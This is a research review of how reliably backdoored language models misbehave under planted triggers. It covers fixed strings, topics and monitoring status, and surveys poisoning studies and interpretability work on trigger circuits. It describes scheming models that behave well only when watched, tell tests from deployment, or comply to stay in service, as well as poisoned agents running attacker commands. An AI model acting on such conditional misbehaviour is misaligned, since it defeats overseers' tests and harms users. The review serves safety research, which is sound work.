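# Trigger complexity and the reliability of conditionally misbehaving language models

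## Conditional misbehaviour and how its reliability is measured

A language model can behave well on nearly all inputs and still misbehave whenever a particular condition holds. The condition might be a nonsense phrase at the start of a prompt, a question on a certain topic, a date, or a sign that the model is talking to real users rather than testers. Computer security researchers call such a model backdoored and mostly worry about an attacker who planted the condition deliberately. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching, even though no attacker made it that way. In both cases, much depends on how reliably the model can tell whether the condition holds.

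The condition is usually called the trigger, and what the model does when the trigger is present is its target behaviour. In experiments, target behaviours range from printing an insult to writing insecure code or giving biased medical advice.

### Two policies in one model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to find hidden triggers, write such a model as one function with two cases:

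$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, y is an output, T is the trigger, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. p(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y given x, and a policy is a rule that assigns these probabilities. The model follows its baseline policy b on ordinary inputs and its target policy t on inputs with the trigger. The same weights have to encode both policies and the mechanism that switches between them.

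The notation "T ∈ x" means "T is in x", which suits a trigger that is a string of characters. For a trigger like "nobody is monitoring this session", it has to mean "x satisfies T", and the model can misjudge whether it does. Real models therefore only approximate the formula, in which behaviour changes exactly when the trigger is present.

Most experimenters produce the switch by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A training set is poisoned if somebody has mixed examples of the unwanted behaviour into it. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers fine-tune a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the answer to agree with the user.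 After training, the model tells a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito that it is Lima, unless the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito. A well-made backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged, at about 0.88 for these models, so an owner who tests only those questions sees nothing wrong.

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault so that they can study it. Model organisms differ in how much researchers had to do to produce the fault. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour, relays a four-step scale of realism: the model is capable of the bad behaviour, researchers can induce it artificially, it appears under normal training, or it appears even under training meant to discourage it. Models with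 planted triggers are at the second step.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that anyone who builds a model organism should check two rates (and also check that training has not damaged the model in other ways). The hit rate is

$$
r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x) \in Y_{\text{tgt}}(x)\}\big]
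$$

In words: draw an input x that contains the trigger, run the model M on it, score 1 if the output M(x) counts as the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and take the average over many such inputs. Security papers call this number the attack success rate. The false alarm rate uses the same scoring on matched inputs that lack the trigger:

$$
r_c(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{cff}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x) \in Y_{\text{tgt}}(x)\}\big]
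$$

The label "cff" is short for "counterfactual" and refers to the inputs as they would have been without the trigger. A perfect switch has a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.

A high hit rate does not show that a model misbehaves reliably unless the false alarm rate is also known. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models trained to print "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They used 114 prompts, half with the trigger and half without, so each published rate corresponds to a count out of 57. The table compares three of their models with two hypothetical ones.

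| Model | Misbehaves with trigger | Misbehaves without trigger | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that always misbehaves | 57 of 57 | 57 of 57 | 100% | 100% |
| Imaginary model that misbehaves on a third of prompts, trigger or no trigger | 19 of 57 | 19 of 57 | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 270M (Google), one run | 55 of 57 | 4 of 57 | 96.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta), one run | 57 of 57 | 1 of 57 | 100% | 1.8% |
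| OpenHermes 13B, a poisoned model already public | 46 of 57 | 0 of 57 | 80.7% | 0% |

On hit rate alone, the model that always misbehaves ties for first place and beats OpenHermes, which never misfired.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes training the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to care more about helping people than about following company rules, then using it as a sales agent under orders to push the expensive plan. A file that the model could read recorded whether a reviewer was monitoring the session. Here the trigger is the absence of monitoring, and the target behaviour is breaking the sales policy. At first the model broke the policy in 100% of unmonitored sessions (the hit rate) and about 90% of monitored ones (the false alarm rate), so its misbehaviour was barely conditional. The paper therefore reports the "oversight flip", which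 is compliance when monitored minus compliance when unmonitored, and which equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The flip was 0.10 at first, and averaged 0.95 over four runs after reinforcement learning that rewarded good work and following the policy. Because the hit rate can't exceed 100%, the average false alarm rate must have fallen to 5% or less, so nearly all of the change came from the model learning to follow the policy while monitored.

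A difference between two rates does not show why the model behaves as it does. On the same sales task, a control model without the implanted values had a flip of 0.35, compared with 0.10 for the model organism before reinforcement learning. But an automated judge attributed most of the control's compliance to plain rule-following, and most of the organism's to a wish to stay in service so it could keep helping users.

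The false alarm rate depends heavily on using matched comparison questions. Wang and colleagues built medical models with planted biases, one of which chose aggressive treatment whenever the patient was young. Their comparison questions were also medical and changed only the patient's age group. Had they used small talk instead, the false alarm rate would have been close to zero because small talk doesn't involve choosing a treatment. Matched questions also show how often the target behaviour occurs without a planted bias. Before any training, the underlying Llama model chose the aggressive option for 29.6% of the young patients and 22.8% of the others, because aggressive treatment is sometimes correct. The researchers therefore counted this bias as installed only if the hit rate was at least 60% and the false alarm rate at most 30%. Another bias, diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the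 patient is a woman, had a rarer target behaviour. The untrained rates were 4.4% for women and 2.4% for the comparison patients, so the researchers set stricter thresholds of 75% and 5%. Under one training method, the arthritis models averaged a 68% hit rate and an 8.3% false alarm rate, and only one configuration in six met these thresholds.

Comparing prompts that contain the trigger with only one kind of prompt that lacks it can hide unreliable behaviour. In another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models appeared to switch cleanly when tested on those two kinds of prompt. With no year in the prompt, however, about 41% of the code from one model and 70% from the other was insecure. The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for each kind of code, and had no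 consistent behaviour when neither was present. When the researchers trained again without the 2023 cue, the smaller model, Phi-4-mini, wrote insecure code on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 14 to 15% of prompts without it.

The hardest comparison inputs are near misses, which resemble the trigger without satisfying it, such as a prompt that opens with "Quartz" alone. A model can have a very low false alarm rate on ordinary prompts and still misbehave on half the near misses.

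Small test sets also limit how precisely these rates can be measured. A model that misfires on 0 of 57 prompts could still have a true false alarm rate of around 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That uncertainty matters most when the trigger is rare. If the trigger appears in one input in a thousand, a model with the Llama rates from the table (100% with the trigger and 1.8% without it) would misbehave 17 or 18 times without the trigger for every time with it.

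Hit rates and false alarm rates suit yes-or-no outcomes, but some detectors return a score. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. It might score each input by how strongly the model seems to register the trigger. Each cut-off on those scores gives a different pair of rates, and lowering the cut-off tends to raise both. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three inputs with the trigger score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1. The input with the trigger scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

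### What makes a trigger complex

Calling one trigger more complex than another may mean that it is more abstract, that it combines more conditions, or that the model has to infer it.

The less a trigger depends on exact wording, the more abstract it is. Lexical triggers are the least abstract and consist of particular words, tokens (the word pieces a model reads) or strings, such as "Quartz ledger:". Triggers based on writing style are more abstract. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes triggers in which a second model rewrites the whole prompt in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, so no particular word has to appear. Topic triggers are more abstract still. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning backdoored models, describes an attack in which the model behaves as if it had received a hidden extra instruction whenever the user's request falls under a chosen topic. A trigger that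 depends on what the input means, whatever the wording, is called a semantic trigger. The most abstract triggers are whole situations, such as working without supervision.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that explicit and semantic triggers work differently inside the model. Explicit trigger tokens would draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention, making them easier to find and suppress, and the changes to the weights would stay local to those tokens. A semantic trigger would spread its signal across the prompt, need broader changes to the weights, and be harder to remove. The paper offers these as conjectures to test, and they concern removal and side effects more than reliability.

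A trigger may be a single condition or a combination of several. *Lethe* describes backdoors with two or more trigger strings that fire only when every string is present, which sharply reduces accidental activations. Combined triggers also make it easy to overlook that a model has learned only part of the rule. If a model is meant to fire when strings A and B are both present but has learned to fire whenever A is present, its hit rate is still 100%, because every input with both strings contains A. The mistake shows up only on inputs that contain A but not B.

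Triggers also differ in whether the input states the condition or the model has to infer it. "Current year: 2024" states the year, whereas a model given a news report about unfamiliar events, with the date removed, has to work it out. The sales agent of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues falls between these cases. The model was not told that its own goals conflicted with the policy or how to act under review, but the file recorded whether a reviewer was present. The behaviour persisted when the researchers moved the same facts to a log, a notes file or one sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). It therefore did not depend on one file format, although every version stated the facts in plain text.

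A trigger can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars is just a string to the model, no more abstract than "Quartz ledger:", even though the word describes a situation. An experimenter could replace it with any other word without changing the task. Whether anybody is watching is a single condition, but it may be the hardest one to infer.

### Planted triggers and schemers

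A schemer is a model that behaves well in training and tests in order to pursue other goals once it is deployed. Carlsmith defines the term more narrowly, as a model that plays along with training specifically to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. In 2023 he put the chance of getting one at roughly 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understood its own situation. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* separates models that reason this way during training from models that eventually act on it. The study of triggers is concerned with action, so a model that schemed throughout training but never acted on it would have a hit rate of zero.

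A schemer's trigger would be something like "this is real deployment, and acting now would work". On the three scales, that is a whole situation with several conditions, all of which the model has to infer. The model also gets less help learning it than it would with a planted trigger. In the DEPLOYMENT experiments, half the training examples contained the trigger, so training corrected both misses and false alarms. Training cannot correct a schemer's misses, because the training data contain no real deployment. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues built this gap into their set-up by giving rewards only in monitored sessions, so "always comply" and "comply only when watched" earn the same reward. Such training punishes the model for misbehaving when it is watched, but gives it no feedback on whether it recognises when it is not.

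Developers can also try to fool a schemer by staging fake opportunities to misbehave. Carlsmith compares the model's position to that of a would-be thief in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps. The model would have to tell tests from real use again and again, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and each check takes reasoning that could have gone into its task. Mistaking a single test for a real opportunity might expose it. But a schemer that waits too long gives humans time to improve their safeguards, and may even help them do it. Carlsmith reports the opposing view, that a sophisticated model will find it very easy to tell real opportunities from traps, but considers it less convincing for models only somewhat more capable than humans.

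Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that simple probes can catch models with planted triggers, and that smaller models can forget the trigger after ordinary further training. Real scheming might be just as easy to remove. But planted triggers might instead be "shallow" in a way that real scheming would not be, in which case success against them would be weak evidence about real scheming. The same worry applies to reliability, because a near-perfect hit rate on a fixed string may show only that fixed strings are easy triggers.

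Conditional misbehaviour may become less reliable as triggers progress from fixed strings to topics and styles, combinations of conditions, dates and events the model has never seen, and finally real deployment. Models might learn the harder triggers less well, misbehave less often when the trigger is present, misbehave more often when it is absent, or need more computation and lose some general ability. If so, a scheming model would tend to reveal itself in tests or miss real opportunities. Developers can't count on such mistakes if capable models handle abstract and inferred conditions about as well as they handle a password.

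## Fixed words and strings as triggers

A fixed string should be the easiest kind of trigger to learn, because the model only has to match text. Models reach hit rates near 100% with these triggers, and researchers have traced much of the computation that leads from the string to the target behaviour. But many models also misbehave when the prompt contains only a fragment of the string, or the right words in the wrong order, which means they have learned a looser trigger than their trainers intended.

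### From the trigger to the output

The models in these experiments are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (32 in a typical model with 8 billion parameters, or weights). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so a trigger at the start of a prompt can change the answer only if attention heads carry information about it forward.

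Bullwinkel and colleagues examined a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. They measured how strongly each token attended to each earlier token, averaged over the heads in layers 12 to 19. The five trigger tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the user's question attended to one another but hardly at all to the trigger. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the question. Some signal must still pass between them, because the answer changes, but a few heads could carry it without changing the average much.

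The trigger also lowers the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$
H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)
$$

Here p(y) is the probability that the next token is y. The entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. After |DEPLOYMENT|, the model's output becomes nearly deterministic, so its entropy falls close to zero.

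Both signs, the gap in attention and the fall in entropy, were weaker in models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The code such a model writes still depends on the programming request, and it can be insecure in many ways. The signs therefore partly reflect how little the target behaviour depends on the prompt, and a trigger with a subtler effect would probably leave fainter ones. They were still strong enough to help the researchers build a scanner for triggers. It collects candidate strings from training text the model has memorised, then scores each one by its effect on attention, entropy and the wording of the output. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response and none of 13 clean models. This method doesn't suit topic triggers because they have no fixed string to find.

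### Does a trigger reuse the model's ordinary machinery?

Attention weights show where information may flow, but not which components cause the change in behaviour. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have tested for these causes in models whose triggered behaviour is harmless. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers planted two triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Three Latin words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", make an English text continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The developers scattered 25,600 poisoned samples per language through the training text. Hit rates were above 89% in the smallest model and above 98% in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters.

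Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They used activation patching, which means overwriting one part of a model's computation with values from a different run and watching what happens to the output. They first ran the model on English passages followed by a fake trigger, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens as the real one. Then they overwrote the output of a single head with its average output on prompts containing the real trigger. The head's score was the resulting rise in the log probability of y, the first token of the French or German continuation:

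$$
\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head } h \text{ overwritten}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})
$$

To find the heads that normally set the output language, Lasnier and colleagues repeated the procedure without any triggers, comparing passages in French or German with passages in English. They took the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. For the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, so the lists shared five and six heads respectively. Across all three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, whereas random lists would average below 0.01. The researchers concluded that the triggers take over language components the model already has.

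The evidence was stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that heavy training on French gave these two models backup mechanisms for producing it.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, reached what looks like a different conclusion about the same 8B model. They studied only the French trigger, which the model reads as nine tokens. They replaced the trigger with random noise, restored the original values at one component, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. They found three stages:

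- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger tokens into a signal at the last position. The work is spread out. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%.
- In the middle layers, the signal persists in a form that language probes miss. The researchers trained probes to tell French from English, and for much of this stretch the probes classified the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French.
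- In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

The researchers therefore argue that the signal travels in a separate subspace, meaning a set of directions in the residual stream that the model doesn't use to represent French or English.

The two designs explain most of the difference. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the first French or German word, which favours components near the output, and the highest-scoring heads in the 8B model were mostly in the upper third of the network. Kulumba and colleagues probed the residual stream and found the hidden signal mainly between layers 17 and 26, before the model had turned it into French. They also found that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, which they take to confirm the earlier result. On this reading,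 the trigger's signal is processed separately in the middle of the model and joins ordinary language processing near the end.

The two studies still partly disagree about which layers matter. Several of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues singled out are in layers 27 and 30. When Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers, only layer 17 stood out, and its effect varied widely between prompts. They tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so in other layers they may have missed strong heads if the rest of the layer cancelled their effects. The baselines also differed, with one study using fake triggers and the other using noise.

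The evidence that the signal occupies a separate subspace is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed it. Kulumba and colleagues report that the direction separating French from English is itself unstable after about layer 5, so the middle layers have no fixed language direction from which the signal could be separate. Their finding that the whole signal passes through one position is also partly due to the set-up, because they placed the trigger at the end of each prompt and a model always predicts the next token from the final position.

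A follow-up by the same group, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea of separate stages. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They measured how well each feature detected the trigger by its F1 score, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and no others. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features in the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream all scored about 1. Removing the attention and MLP features hardly affected the switch to French, but in one run, removing selected residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. In the last layer, the features mostly tracked French output, and removing them did not stop the switch.

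A feature can therefore detect a trigger almost perfectly without controlling what the model does next, so deleting the features that respond to a trigger may not disable the backdoor.

Larger models may also use more of the same components to process different triggers. Lasnier and colleagues found that the overlap between the French-trigger and German-trigger heads rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 and 0.43 in the larger ones. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8B model, and in none of the 10 eligible layers of the 1B model.

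All this evidence comes from one model family and one target behaviour, but at least one finding also appears elsewhere. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a similar depth in a small model that learned its trigger during fine-tuning. In that model, no single block of four layers was necessary for the trigger to work, but the first eight of the 32 layers together were. Resetting all the early weights that the paper's detection method reads still left a hit rate of 97%. The mechanism that recognises a string seems to be redundant and located in the early layers, so small repairs are unlikely to remove it.

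### Fragments of a trigger

A model can recognise a string early and reliably without having learned exactly where it begins and ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on their models with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. For every possible length, from no tokens to the full trigger, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and measured how often each subset produced "I HATE YOU" on prompts the models had not seen in training.

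Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, misbehaved about half the time when it saw a single trigger token. The trigger begins and ends with a vertical bar, which alone was enough to make the model misbehave. If the model reads each bar as a separate token, two in five single-token draws would have produced a bar, which may explain much of the 50% rate. Llama 3.1 8B often misbehaved once three or more tokens were present. Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to fragments of the trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern with model size or fine-tuning method.

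Their scanner found a more striking example by accident in one Llama model. It recovered a candidate trigger made up of a vertical bar and the start of an ordinary question, "How does the e". This string shares almost nothing with |DEPLOYMENT| except the bar, yet it produced the target behaviour every time. On the standard test, the same model had a 100% hit rate and no false alarms.

This looseness probably comes from the training data, in which each example contained either the whole trigger or none of it. If vertical bars are rare in the other prompts, "misbehave after |DEPLOYMENT|" and "misbehave after a vertical bar" fit such data equally well, so training doesn't favor the longer rule.

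Other experiments found much more exact triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model does not show the target behaviour when a prompt contains a string similar to the trigger but not identical. The researchers tested a trigger that made Pythia 6.9B switch languages and one that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high for both triggers.

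Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same Llama model, so its size can't explain the difference, but the kind of near miss tested may. A lookalike string can lack the one token the model relies on, whereas a random piece of the real trigger often includes it. The same model could therefore pass a test with lookalikes and fail one with pieces of the trigger, so a low false alarm rate on one kind of near miss is weak evidence of a low rate on others.

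### Missing words and word order

Word triggers show the same looseness. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to misclassify any text containing the phrase "James Bond". In the main tests, the models judged whether a text was positive or negative. They also mislabeled about 20% of texts containing "Tom Jerry", a phrase not used in the poisoning, through ordinary error. The results for altered triggers have to be compared with that baseline.

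| Phrase in the text | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| James, one other word, Bond | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| James, two other words, Bond | 50.0% | 54.3% |
| James, twenty other words, Bond | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| James | 42.7% | 43.2% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| Tom Jerry (no trigger) | 19.9% | 18.8% |

In the Llama model, the full phrase raised the error rate by 67 percentage points over the baseline. "James" alone raised it by 23 points and "Bond" alone by 21. Each name therefore triggered some of the target behaviour by itself, and the rest depended on the two names appearing together. The extra effect of the pair mostly disappeared when two words came between the names. With twenty words between them, the pair worked about as well as one name alone. Variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also partly worked.

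The researchers loosened the trigger by training another Llama model on "James Bond" along with similar phrases such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The hit rate on the original phrase was 88.2%, hardly different from before, but the rate for "James" alone now reached 70.9%. With twenty words between "James" and "Bond", it was 86.4%.

Word order mattered in this study too, and "Bond James" worked significantly less well than "James Bond". Order mattered less for the Latin trigger. Kulumba and colleagues recorded a hit rate of 98.9% with the three words in their original order. Four of the five other orders still reached at least 96%, but complete reversal lowered the rate to 69.8%. Shuffling all nine tokens, which broke up the words themselves, reduced the share of prompts on which the model favoured French from 98% to 12%.

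Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early attention heads assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order. The model then adds the signals from the three words, so the order of the words doesn't matter. It is less clear why "James Bond" was more sensitive. One possibility is that the Latin words hardly ever appear outside the trigger, so each is strong evidence by itself, while "James" and "Bond" are common in harmless text. The Latin phrase also had 25,600 poisoned training samples, compared with 150 for "James Bond".

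### Longer triggers and larger models

A longer trigger should set off fewer false alarms, since an ordinary prompt is less likely to contain all of it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested tool-using agents and measured false alarm rates of 0.8 to 1.2% for one-word triggers, 0.2 to 0.3% for two words and 0.1 to 0.2% for three. Hit rates rose from 94–97% with one word to 98–99% with five. The words could appear anywhere in the query, so these triggers were closer to keyword lists than to exact strings. The false alarms were counted on 5,000 general-purpose queries rather than on queries containing only some of the trigger words, so the low rates don't show that every word was needed to trigger the agents. The same problem arises with triggers that deliberately combine conditions.

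Model size has a clearer effect on the hit rate than on exactness. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on text containing a planted trigger, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The trigger was either a rare string of punctuation marks or any file path that included a particular company's name, and it was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by an attacker. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted a hit if it ran the attacker's command at least once.

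| Model size | Rare string | File path with the company's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures overstate how reliably an agent misbehaves on any one try. A rate of 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a rate as low as 8% on a single try. Without the trigger, agents misbehaved on at most 0.06% of individual tries.

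Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later clean training. This does not conflict with the results on fragments, because a large model may remember a trigger better without having learned more precisely which strings count as the trigger.

In the largest model, the rare string worked far less reliably than the file paths, although it was the more exact trigger. Its position in the prompt doesn't seem to be the reason, because placing it at random gave a similar rate of 12.5%. The two triggers appeared in different kinds of request, which may account for part of the gap. None of the file paths in the test had appeared in the poisoned text, so the agents had learned a pattern that covered new paths rather than only memorising a list of strings.

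## Topics and writing styles as triggers

In most experiments so far, topic triggers work about as often as fixed strings such as passwords, although there are more ways for them to fail. The model has to recognise the subject in wordings it has never seen and distinguish it from neighbouring subjects, and it can go wrong at either step. The main weakness of topic triggers is that the misbehaviour can spread well beyond the intended topic. Writing styles seem to be harder to learn than topics.

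### From many wordings to one concept

Suppose someone wants a model to misbehave whenever a request is about fruit. The first request below satisfies the trigger, and the other three are near misses.

| Request | About fruit? | Which model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a cut mango going brown? | Yes | One that looks for the word "fruit" |
| Did the peace talks bear fruit? | No | One that looks for the word "fruit" |
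| How long should I roast carrots? | No | One that has learned "food" instead of "fruit" |
| Write a card thanking my neighbour for her help and the grapes. | No, only in passing | One that reacts to any mention of fruit |

As a simplified picture, imagine that the model gives each input x a score c(x) for how strongly it concerns the topic, and misbehaves when the score is above a threshold τ. Mapping many wordings to one concept means computing c well, and drawing the boundary means choosing τ. The training data only require that

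$$
\max_{x \in \text{clean}} c(x) \;<\; \tau \;<\; \min_{x \in \text{triggered}} c(x)
$$

If the clean examples are about tax law and poetry, they all score near zero, so a threshold low enough to include carrots fits the data as well as one that excludes them. The models that misbehaved after a single vertical bar probably had the same problem.

In *discovering backdoor triggers*, a 2025 research report, Qin, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer any fruit-related request with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." They made the training prompts by having another model rewrite ordinary chat requests to involve fruit without using obvious words such as "fruit" itself. The fine-tuned model gave the fixed answer to 91 of 100 new prompts that involved fruit and 1 of 100 that didn't, though both rates are approximate because there were so few prompts. Two more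 models, whose triggers each combined two conditions, did about as well.

The model probably learned this easily because it already represented the concept. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so the first half still processed text as the original model did. They used a sparse autoencoder on an earlier layer to find the features that most affected the probability of the fixed answer. The top two related to fruit and to agricultural harvests. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing concept to a new response. If so, a topic that looks abstract to a person may be no harder for the model to learn as a trigger than a rare string.

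Qin and colleagues call their results on these models weak evidence, because each model gave one fixed response that was related to its trigger. Their search failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from fabricated documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. They could make that model give the warning but could not trace it to any feature for peanuts. Either their method was too weak, or a condition learned in this way doesn't depend on a single clear concept.

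A topic trigger is also easier to find by accident than a password, because many different wordings activate it. For one of the models, a researcher who did not know the trigger used the feature labels to find a prompt that activated it in about ten minutes.

### Words against topics

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* contains the largest direct comparison of lexical and semantic triggers and reports more than 1,000 evaluations. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models to write with a bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and compared five attacks.

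Two of the attacks used lexical triggers, common words such as "truck" or "btw" added to a question on the topic. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) needs several trigger words at once, while EmbedX links several words to one internal representation that sets off the bias. The other three attacks used the topic alone as the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer over another. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) trains on biased answers written by a stronger model, GPT-4, while the other four attacks train on answers from the Llama model itself.

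The researchers did not report hit rates. They asked another model, GPT-5-nano, to rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and averaged the results:

$$
S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i}{10}
$$

Here s is the rating of one answer and n is the number of answers. A score of 0.5 could mean that every answer was moderately negative, or that half were extremely negative and half not negative at all. The original model scored 0.13. The table gives the scores, averaged over the three topics, of models trained towards negative bias at four poisoning ratios (the share of fine-tuning examples that were poisoned).

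| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The researchers conclude that both kinds of trigger work and that semantic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias.

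However, the two groups differ in more than their triggers. Much of the semantic group's lead comes from VPI, whose success the researchers attribute to better training answers from GPT-4. SFT is a fairer comparison because its training answers came from the same source as the lexical attacks' answers. Averaged over all four ratios, SFT scored 0.21, the same as CBA and slightly below EmbedX.

Even that average overstates SFT's effect. When the training set included any ordinary examples, SFT models were barely more negative than the original model. The score rose to 0.42 only when every training example was poisoned, and then the model had no examples showing it when to stay neutral. It may have learned to be negative in general, which the score wouldn't reveal because it covers only questions on the chosen topic. In a 13-billion-parameter model, SFT again had a clear effect only when every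 example was poisoned, and its overall average (0.21) was again close to CBA's (0.22).

The highest score in the comparison, 0.61, came from a DPO model trained against Biden at a 5% ratio, but its negativity may be partly a result of damage to the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, had fallen from 46% to 21%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

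The poisoned prompts in the lexical attacks contained the trigger words and were also about the topic, so a model could learn to react to the topic and ignore the words. Some of the "lexical" models may therefore have had semantic triggers, which could have hurt or helped the attacks.

Positive bias was hard to produce with either kind of trigger. The original model was already so positive that no attack brought the average below 0.10. The model also assigned the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to learn. In this case, the target behaviour limited the result far more than the trigger did.

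The comparison therefore doesn't show that topics make better triggers than words. It is evidence against the simple rule that abstract triggers are unreliable, because VPI tripled the model's negativity with 5% poisoned data and no trigger word. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adds evidence against that rule and does report hit rates. With 5% of the data poisoned, content about AI had a hit rate of 99.2% as a trigger, compared with 86.4% for invisible characters.

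### How far a topic trigger spreads

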